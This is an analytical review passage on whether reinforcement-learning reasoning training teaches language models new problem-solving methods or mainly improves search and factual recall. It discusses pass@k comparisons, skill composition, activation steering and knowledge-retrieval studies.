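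The argument explains why existing sound solutions become more common, but it doesn't show that new ones appear. The trained model's measured lead at 1,024 attempts is better evidence for new solutions, though it depends on how accurately the judge graded the answers. Base models often write untidy answers, and if the judge wrongly rejected those, the comparison would be biased towards the trained model.

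Luck can't explain the programming results either, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. But these results conflict. Yue and colleagues found the usual crossover, while Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer edition of LiveCodeBench.

### Longer and staged training

Wen and colleagues mention one group's suggestion that the early training runs may have found no new ways to solve problems because they stuck to a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Longer training alone didn't help in the Omni-MATH experiment, which reused a small set of problems. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 let the trained model solve somewhat more problems at large k, though still fewer than its base model.

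Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, changed which problems a model trains on as it improves. They first measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, up to 256. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, 10 that it solved only after about 32 attempts and 10 that it just failed to solve within 256. Next, they used ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems hard enough to stretch the model but easy enough for it to solve sometimes. Each model went through three rounds of this process.

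Training with a teacher's successful solutions to problems the model had not solved raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters tested on MATH500 and two years of the AIME. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training can therefore expand the set of problems a model can solve, but reinforcement learning alone may not have done so. A few hundred good examples were also enough to greatly improve a standard model's results on medium AIME problems.

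Learning from a teacher model, or distillation, does seem to teach new methods. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Many released reasoning models learned partly or wholly by distillation, so the answer to this section's question depends on how a model was trained.

### Combining known steps

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something new comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know which skills a model started with. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 simple operations on strings of text, such as removing repeated characters, and gave them meaningless names. They taught Llama 3.1 8B each operation separately, then hid the definitions. Next, they had the model predict the result of applying one operation to the output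 of another, and rewarded it only when the final string was right.

Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations also improved accuracy on longer chains. For operations the model had not combined in training, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on those operations to about 90%, but accuracy on chains of three stayed near zero. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same pairs raised accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point.

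A success rate of roughly 35% per link before training and 65% after it would produce both gains. Practising single operations didn't help, so they can't have been the main obstacle. The model apparently had trouble passing the result of one operation to the next. Its errors support this, since mistakes about how the operations fit together became much rarer and over half of the remaining failures came from getting a single operation wrong. Yuan and colleagues call the ability to combine operations a new skill. The result also fits the example of the 20-step problem, where more reliable steps make a previously hopeless problem solvable.

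They argue that average pass@k scores can hide cases where training teaches a model new ways to solve problems. On problems that a base model solves given enough attempts, training adds little except reliability. On longer chains, where the base model almost always failed even with many attempts, training raised pass@k substantially. If a benchmark contains mostly the easier problems, the average will make it look as if training only makes existing solutions more reliable.

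Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) got a similar result in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, using a small model whose entire training data they controlled. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. *Composition-RL* (2026) used problems closer to ordinary mathematics, joined so that the answer to one feeds into the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training on joined pairs, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%.

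In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that what models learned through reinforcement learning carried over to games with more numbers and to forms of expression absent from training. Models first mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), but still struggled with those nested to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), even at the same depth. Difficulty therefore depended on how the steps fit together as well as how many there were.

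In other experiments, reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills they had only learned separately. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) tested GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, on a model that had learned two operations separately but never together. The model scored 0% on the combination both before and after reinforcement learning. The training helped only when the model's earlier training had included some combined examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended chains of calculations from two parts to between three and five, but only if the model had already seen two-part examples.

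The starting success rate may explain most of this disagreement. The Llama model already solved about 5% of three-operation chains before this training, so it presumably solved more of the two-operation chains it practised on, and training could reinforce those successes. A model that starts at 0% has no successes to reinforce. The Llama model's pre-training on code and mathematics probably also included many nested operations, even if not these ones.

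However, models don't always combine the skills they have. *OMEGA* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy often exceeded 69% on each skill, but gains were limited on problems that needed two together. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. Like the observation-heavy programming problems, these seem to need an idea the model rarely or never generates.

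### Steering a base model

If reinforcement learning mainly changes when a model uses abilities it already has, an outside signal might get a base model to use them without retraining. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They extracted 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from a reasoning model's activations. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activations that made such a step more likely.

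The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to choose which kind of step to encourage, then added the direction for that kind of step to the base model. In four pairs whose reasoning model was trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models, with steering on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery to 20–28% in the two pairs tested.

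The average hides a difference by difficulty in the two larger pairs:

| Accuracy (%) | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, school word problems | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| 32B, school word problems | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
| 32B, MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |

Measured in logits, steering recovered about 80% of the gap on the word problems and 40% on MATH500. Timing therefore seems to account for most of what training adds on easy problems and less on harder ones. The two smaller model pairs showed no such drop, but their reasoning models also gained much less on MATH500.

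The experiment probably overstates how much the base model can do alone. The base model needs the reasoning model to choose when to apply each direction, and the researchers fitted the directions to the reasoning model's next tokens. Some of the recovered gap may also have little to do with reasoning, since base models often ramble or fail to finish an answer. The experiment also limited each solution to 2,048 tokens, which excluded the very long chains of thought that reasoning models use on contest problems.

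Steering worked far less well for models distilled from a teacher model. Four of these models and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, averaged only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation changes the reasoning steps themselves, though they acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding the right directions in these models.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version. They had the base model process reasoning written by the distilled model, then took the difference between its activations shortly before the text backtracked and its average activations. Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made it write words like "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model's activations had no such effect.

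The base model therefore represented something relevant to backtracking but didn't use it to backtrack, and training connected that signal to a new behaviour. This agrees with the steering experiment, where the same pair recovered almost none of the gap. The evidence comes from only one pair, however. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

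There is less evidence on whether the internal process changes with difficulty. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without its thinking phase on contest mathematics at three levels of difficulty. They broke its activations into features, which are patterns that tend to have a recognisable meaning. The strongest feature during thinking was associated with trial and error and was about equally strong at all three levels. It accounted for 82% of the 100 strongest activations on the easy problems and 100% on the hard ones. Without thinking, the leading feature was associated with mathematical formatting, and its share rose from 37% on the easy problems to 100% on the hard ones.

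Cheng and colleagues conclude that thinking follows one stable process, while direct answering adapts to the problem. But the easy level had 40 problems and the hard level 503, and the 100 strongest activations from a larger pool tend to come from whichever feature can reach the highest values. This difference in pool size could produce much of the rise in both modes. The study also didn't compare accuracy between the modes. Suppressing the main thinking features made the model ramble and stop formatting its answers, so it impaired much more than reasoning.

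### Better search with familiar moves

These results support a limited version of the claim that reasoning training improves search. Base models already check their work, backtrack and try another approach some of the time. Reinforcement learning makes them do so at more useful moments, so one attempt often solves a problem that used to take dozens. The gains are largest on problems that need a long chain of known steps, as long as the model sometimes succeeds on shorter chains.

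Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the change during training. They separated phrases that direct a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", from calculations and other routine text. Early on, the models quickly became more certain about the routine steps. The variety of directing phrases then grew, along with accuracy and answer length. Models that were stronger at the start passed through the first phase quickly or skipped it.

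This order makes sense, because trying more approaches doesn't help much if the model gets the arithmetic wrong in all of them. It also suggests that lower pass@k at large k doesn't necessarily mean less exploration within each attempt. A trained model's attempts may resemble one another more because each already tries several approaches. However, a wider range of phrases doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of methods, and longer answers have more room for such phrases.

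### From small models to frontier ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the cost of reinforcement learning. Many of the experiments also used Qwen models and a few thousand mathematics problems. Yuan and colleagues chose Llama partly because its earlier training was less likely to have covered similar tasks.

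Using a larger base model could make reinforcement learning either more or less likely to teach new methods. A larger model has probably learned more methods in pre-training, which leaves fewer for reinforcement learning to add. Among the distilled models in the steering experiment, the larger ones recovered more of the gap. But a larger model also solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so training has more successes to build on. If practice on pairs leads to chains of three and four, a long run on steadily harder problems might go much further than 450 steps on 2,000 problems. Comparing a frontier reasoning model with its own base at hundreds of attempts per problem would help answer the question, but none of these studies had access to both models.

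## Do reasoning models draw on more knowledge, or reach what they know more often?

Reasoning mostly makes a model more likely to recall what it already knows. The same model recalls more facts with thinking on than with it off, and turning thinking on can't add knowledge to its weights. But the gain on plain factual questions is modest compared with the gain in mathematics. When a small model works on a problem without the right facts, providing them can help more than reasoning training does.

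### Remembered solutions

The simplest knowledge a model could use is the memory of a solution it saw in training. If o1's scores came from such memories, it should do worse on problems that are equally hard but difficult to find online. Li, Luo and Pan (2024) tested this in *OpenAI-o1 AB Testing* with o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. They collected 60 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are easy to find, and 60 from the Chinese national team's training camp, which are less public. They excluded problems that ask for a proof and checked only the final answers to the rest.

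| Correct answers | Olympiad | Chinese camp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find every number or function that fits | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 19 of 27 (70.4%) |
| Solve an equation or optimise something | 3 of 14 (21.4%) | 5 of 23 (21.7%) |
| Both types | 19 of 37 (51.4%) | 24 of 50 (48.0%) |

Within each type, the results for the two sets were almost equal. The overall difference of 3.4 points exists only because the olympiad set has a larger share of the type o1-mini is good at.

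Li and colleagues conclude that o1-mini reasons and doesn't rely on memory, but the test is too small to carry that. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.514 \times 0.486}{37} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{50}} \approx 0.11$$

so the 95% interval runs from about −18 to +25 points. Memorisation could have added 20 points to the olympiad score without this test detecting it. The formula in the paper leaves out the sample sizes altogether, and by that formula even 90% against 10% would not count as a significant difference. The paper also lists 39.97% for GPT-4o as a benchmark. That is GPT-4o's overall score on OlympicArena, a different collection of problems, so it can't show how much o1-mini gained over a standard model.

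One problem asks for all positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *ab* − *c*, *bc* − *a* and *ca* − *b* are powers of 2. o1-mini fixed *a*, solved for *b* and *c* in terms of two powers of 2, and plugged in values until it had a list. The list was correct, but o1-mini had not derived a complete solution. Trial and error works as well on a new problem as on a famous one, which may be why o1-mini did so much better on "find every" problems in both sets.

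Memorised solutions also don't easily explain the gap between the two models in a matched pair, since both start from the same base model. If anything, memorisation should narrow the gap on old tests, which may be why it is smaller on the 2024 AIME than on the 2025 one.

### Recalling single facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking helps models recall single facts, even though such recall needs no chain of steps. They tested three hybrid models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which generates questions from simple templates.

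All three models did better with thinking on, and the gap often widened as they made more attempts, up to 100 per question. On SimpleQA, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of *k*. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained ones at large *k* in mathematics, but both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Yue and colleagues tested what training had added, and both of their models wrote out their reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues kept the weights the same and compared thinking with answering directly.

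Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that thinking helped more on SimpleQA questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on the rest. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking helps with factual questions because some of them take several steps. About a tenth of the questions are labelled as having more than one step, and with so few complex questions the estimate is imprecise, but a large extra benefit should have been visible.

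### Filler text and related facts

In one experiment, the researchers replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's chains of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. On a single attempt, accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on the SimpleQA questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

Repeating the filler sentence consistently worked better than including it just once, so thinking mode alone doesn't explain the benefit. More filler helped only up to a point. On the SimpleQA questions, the benefit grew up to 2,048 tokens and shrank from 4,096 on.

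Elsewhere, the paper reports single-attempt scores of 27.9% and 56.9% with ordinary thinking. If those figures are comparable, meaningless text produced about four-fifths of the single-attempt gain. Over many attempts, meaningless text did clearly worse than real thinking.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that filler lets a model get around the depth limit of a single pass. This fits poorly with Brown-Cohen and colleagues' argument that a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through a written token, because filler is fixed in advance and can't carry results. Filler does give the model more positions at which to compute simultaneously, so the benefit looks more like extra parallel work than a longer chain of steps.

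The other experiment tested whether the content of the chain of thought helps. A language model extracted the facts from each chain of thought, then removed any that repeated the question or tied the answer to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered better with this list than with filler of similar length, even with thinking off. With thinking on, it did as well on EntityQuestions with the short list as with the full chain of thought. The researchers call this effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce.

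In the paper's example, the model has to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it named a king from another dynasty. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Even with thinking off, it answered correctly when given that list without the answer, but it named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. The example is good but slightly odd for single-fact recall, because listing nine kings and naming the next involves counting as well as remembering.

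Priming can also go wrong, since the model supplies the facts itself. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check the facts in 100 of its own chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA, chains with only correct facts ended in a right answer 41.4% of the time, against 26.4% for those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These gaps overstate the harm, because hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. Among chains for the same question, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. Even that doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because an attempt that is going badly may produce both.

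### How large the recall gain is

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested the same models on mathematics and on trivia from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions. They suppressed thinking by making the models begin with an empty thinking section.

| Accuracy (%) | Thinking suppressed | Thinking on | Gain in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
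| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 25.9 | 80.9 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 0.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, MATH | 71.6 | 85.8 | 0.9 |

GPT-OSS gains about four times as much in mathematics as in trivia, even when the gains are measured in logits. For Olmo the ratio is only about one and a half, but its 71.6% score in mathematics without thinking suggests that it still worked through the problems in its answer. A third model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, gained about one point on trivia and nothing on MATH.

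Thinking helps with recall, but a gain of 0.6 logits is much smaller than the same models' gains in mathematics. In OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, the gain on SimpleQA was only 0.1 logits, though GPT-4o could write before answering.

Developers have mostly trained models to reason about mathematics and code, so there may be room to improve recall. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA using reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the answer. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Its score on SimpleQA barely changed, from 3.5% to 4.1%.

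The chains of thought didn't look better after training. They grew from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and the trained model often just named the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt don't think better reasoning can be cleanly separated from better selection among first guesses.

### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact or that it couldn't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

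The test for whether a model has stored a fact has two versions. In one, the model continues the source passage, which is cut off just before the answer. In the other, the same passage is followed by a direct question. The model answers each version eight times without thinking, and the fact counts as stored if more than half of its gradable answers to either version are right. The idea is that a model that learned the fact from this text should be able to finish it.

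A fact counts as known only if the model passes a harder test without the passage, answering each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two differently worded questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

By these tests, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, but only 11% or 12% with thinking. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered only 5% to 15% of those that the model hadn't stored (up to 20% in another passage of the paper).

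The two tests aren't equally strict, which inflates the number of facts that look stored but out of reach. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each question independently. It would pass at least one of the two storage tests 96% of the time but all four knowledge tests only 41% of the time, even with no special difficulty in retrieval. In practice, results on questions about the same fact are surely correlated, so the effect is smaller. The source passage may also contain clues, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context.

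The difference between 40–65% and 5–15% is harder to explain away, because both figures come from the same four questions. It doesn't quite prove better retrieval, since inference could also produce a difference. A model that hasn't stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues prefer retrieval as the simpler explanation because none of these facts takes several steps to derive. They also checked whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one happens to be right. In models trained to think, it made correct answers more consistent.

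Reversed questions provide separate evidence that the knowledge is present. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. A model that can pick Oasis from a list but can't name the band without the list has evidently stored some link between Oasis and the subject of the question.

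### Rare facts

Thinking seems to help most with facts that are hard to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested how often Gemini 3 Pro recalled stored facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Without thinking, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

Measured in logits, the popular facts gained more than the rare ones, about 1.4 against 1.1, so the larger percentage-point gain on rare facts comes from the ceiling. GPT-5's gain on reversed questions is still larger in logits, but only slightly. It gained 19 points on those and 12 on the others, or roughly 1.5 logits against 1.3. These conversions are rough, because a fact counts as known only if it passes a threshold on all four questions. They provide no evidence that thinking is especially good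 at reaching obscure facts.

### Working down a hierarchy

Some facts belong to an organized system, and a model can use its structure to find them. In the medical coding system ICD-9-CM, for example, code 57.95 means replacing an indwelling urinary catheter. A model that can't recall this directly may still remember which chapter covers the urinary system and which of its codes concern the bladder, and use that to narrow down the answer.

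Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes. They prompted models to give only the answer, to give the answer with an explanation, or to go through the relevant part of the code hierarchy before answering.

| Accuracy (%), majority of three runs | Answer only | With explanation | Walk through hierarchy |
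| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Gap in points | 23.7 | 15.8 | 7.5 |

The prompt described how to search for an answer and contained no information about medical codes, yet it removed two-thirds of the gap between V3 and R1. R1's results barely changed, presumably because it already searched this way. V3 must therefore have stored much of the knowledge it had seemed to lack.

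Zhang and colleagues tested eight pairs of standard and reasoning models, and the gap on medical codes shrank in every pair. The standard model came out slightly ahead in three pairs, partly because reasoning models got worse. For example, Qwen3-235B's reasoning version dropped from 64.1% to 58.0% when it had to follow the prescribed steps.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers used it to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts that the model had answered wrongly three times and whose parts never appeared together in a large collection of web text. They then tested the model on facts that are common in that text but that it had also answered wrongly three times. These facts involved different kinds of relation from those in training. Accuracy on them rose from 0% to 10.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the correct answers to the same training questions raised it only to about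 1%. A model that failed three times might succeed on the fourth try by luck, but the 1% result suggests that luck contributed little.

Most of the benefit came from repeatedly training the model on its own new attempts. Fine-tuning on correct attempts collected once, before training began, reached 2.4%. Collecting new attempts throughout training reached 9.6%, about the same as full reinforcement learning. The gain is small, and the model still could not recall nine-tenths of the common facts.

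Distillation helped less with recall than it does with mathematics. Without instructions on how to look for the answer, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 37.5% on the medical codes, compared with 37.9% for the standard model of the same size and 48.2% for the reasoning version. Among 40 of the distilled model's wrong answers, the most common fault was writing "wait" and seeming to reconsider, but never abandoning the first idea.

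A further test varied how many steps a model had to take through a hierarchy. Models were given two patent codes and had to name the nearest category that contains both. V3 scored higher at reproducing the shortest paths (0.865 against 0.725), but R1 was ahead from four steps on and led by 0.107 at six. With only 20 questions at each length, the test can't show exactly where R1 overtakes V3. Still, an advantage for R1 on longer paths is what we should expect if recall takes several dependent steps.

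### Giving a model the facts

If models failed only because they couldn't retrieve the facts they needed, giving them those facts should make reasoning training redundant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted general statements of fact from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on science questions and gave them to smaller models before each question. The statements were not allowed to refer to the question's details or reveal the answer, and a manual check of 300 chains of thought found none that did.

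The questions came from GPQA. The smaller models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a standard version and a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning in mathematics and science. As a control, each model also received statements from its own reasoning, which made little difference.

| Accuracy (%) | With its own statements | With R1's statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, standard | 34.2 | 47.2 |
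| Qwen, reasoning | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama, standard | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, reasoning | 39.4 | 54.7 |

R1's statements helped the standard models more than reasoning training did. Qwen gained 13 points from the statements and 7 from the training, while Llama gained 14 from the statements and 10 from the training.

With both reasoning training and R1's statements, Qwen gained 20 points and Llama gained 26, nearly the sum of the separate gains. Reasoning training therefore added about as much when the models were given the statements as when they weren't. It should have added much less if it worked mainly by helping them recall the facts in those statements. On these questions, small models seem to get most of the benefit of reasoning training from using facts better, or from recalling other facts that R1 never mentioned.

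The experiment doesn't show whether a model lacked the facts in the statements or had them and failed to recall them, and Li and colleagues note both possibilities. The statements also contain only the facts R1 brought up while working on the problem, a small part of what it has learned. This narrows down which facts are likely to be relevant, so some of the gain comes from R1's search as well as its knowledge.

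In a follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the small models on mathematics alone, then gave the standard versions statements from the fine-tuned models' reasoning about science questions. On MMLU-Pro, the standard Qwen scored 63.7% with these statements and 59.0% with statements from its own reasoning. Yet when questioned directly about the facts in these statements, it did as well as the mathematics version (82.5% against 81.5%). Training on mathematics had therefore made the model mention more useful facts rather than taught it those facts.

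Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, stopped small reasoning models partway through failed attempts and tried different ways of continuing. At dead ends, where none of eight ordinary continuations had reached the answer, adding a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped a little. A short piece of relevant information from a much stronger model helped far more, while information meant for another problem did almost nothing. Dead ends were much more common in science than in mathematics.

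Lee and colleagues call these knowledge bottlenecks, but eight failures don't rule out a small chance of recovery, and the stronger model's hint could point to a method instead of a fact. The larger models also made better use of the same kind of hint, so information alone wasn't enough.

### Facts and methods

Knowledge includes methods as well as facts, and reasoning models seem to benefit more from being given methods. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), Wu, Sachan and colleagues cut existing chains of thought into 32 million short entries, each pairing a small question with a general procedure for answering it. When a model starts thinking, it writes down what it needs to work out first, and the system inserts the procedures stored for similar questions.

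They tested three reasoning models on six sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, with eight attempts per problem. Average accuracy across all models and problem sets was 50.0% without any help and 58.0% with the procedures. Part of the gain came from keeping only the shorter half of the attempts, which tend to be right more often. That selection alone raised average accuracy to 53.3%, so the procedures added just under 5 points.

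Ordinary documents helped much less. Pages from a Google search brought the average to about 51%, and passages from a large curated collection lowered it to about 44%. In a separate comparison, documents from the curated collection modestly improved standard models' results, while matching reasoning models often gained little or got worse.

These results don't separate the kind of knowledge from the way the model receives it. The procedures were short, matched to a single sub-problem and inserted into the model's thinking, while the documents were long and came before the question. When Wu and colleagues supplied the openings of existing chains of thought, a short summary of one, or general templates, the average score fell below the score without help. They also tried facts and procedures written specially for the problem, and procedures still helped more. But a procedure often contains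 a theorem or formula along with instructions for using it, and the researchers call the distinction between facts and procedures "functional rather than absolute".

### Gains by subject on one scale

Gains on trivia and on science are hard to compare because the studies use different models and different scores. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) puts several kinds of problem on a single scale. Its 820 original problems need only widely available knowledge but require combining several skills. One is the river-crossing puzzle with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, with added weight limits that rule out the textbook solution.

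The researchers treated each model at each thinking level as a separate test-taker. They estimated each test-taker's ability, in logits, by fitting a version of the two-parameter extension of the Rasch model that corrected for how lenient each AI judge was. Eleven models took the test at several thinking levels, and some improved a lot from low to high. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 logits and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.17.

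Raising the amount of thinking from low to medium helped most on spatial and intuitive problems (a gain of 0.42) and on quantitative and procedural ones (0.37 each). Logical problems gained 0.31, and problems about meeting a list of constraints gained 0.17. From medium to high, logical problems gained most (0.26), followed by quantitative ones (0.22), while world knowledge and spatial problems gained only 0.12 or 0.13. When problems were labeled more finely, those that rely on knowledge or looking things up gained least from extra thinking.

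Difficulty doesn't explain this ranking. The world knowledge problems are among the harder ones in GIM, along with the logical and quantitative ones, but they gained only about half as much as the logical problems from the last increase in thinking. Similarly, in the trivia results, recall improved, but less than mathematics did.

However, the categories overlap heavily. Patel and colleagues point out that most problems draw on several skills but are labeled only by the most prominent one, which tends to make differences between subjects look smaller than they are. The comparison also covers only steps between thinking levels, so it can't show what the first bit of thinking adds to recall. And because GIM avoids specialist facts, we can learn little from it about questions that depend on obscure ones.

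### Recall as a kind of search

Another GIM problem presents a letter dated 4 October 1955, with a ZIP code in its letterhead, and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the letter is probably a fake and the meeting probably never took place. A model may well have stored that date, but the date helps only if the model checks the letterhead, which the question doesn't tell it to do. If a model failed here, it would be hard to tell whether it lacked the fact or didn't search for it.

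In most of the evidence on recall, models try one piece of knowledge to reach another, as when they list the kings of Nepal or narrow down a medical code by chapter. Results on reversed questions suggest this works because models can often recognise an answer that they can't produce at once. A model can use its chain of thought to propose candidates until one fits, which is also how o1-mini found its powers of 2. Reasoning may help in a similar way on hard programming problems, where a model that knows a data structure still has to notice that the problem calls for it. In LiveCodeBench Pro, reasoning models gained a lot on knowledge-heavy problem types such as segment trees.

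Small improvements in recall can also compound over a long problem. Suppose a solution needs five facts and a model recalls each independently with a probability of 80%, so it recalls all five about 33% of the time. If thinking raises the log-odds of recalling each fact by 0.6, as it did on TriviaQA, the chance for one fact rises to 88% and the chance for all five to about 52%. A model could therefore gain more on problems that need many facts than on questions that need one, for the same reason that it gains more on problems with many steps.

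None of this lets a model recall a fact it never learned. But the earlier example of the "appeal to ignorance" fallacy needs a small correction, because someone who has met the term but can't quite recall it may remember it by going through the names of other fallacies.
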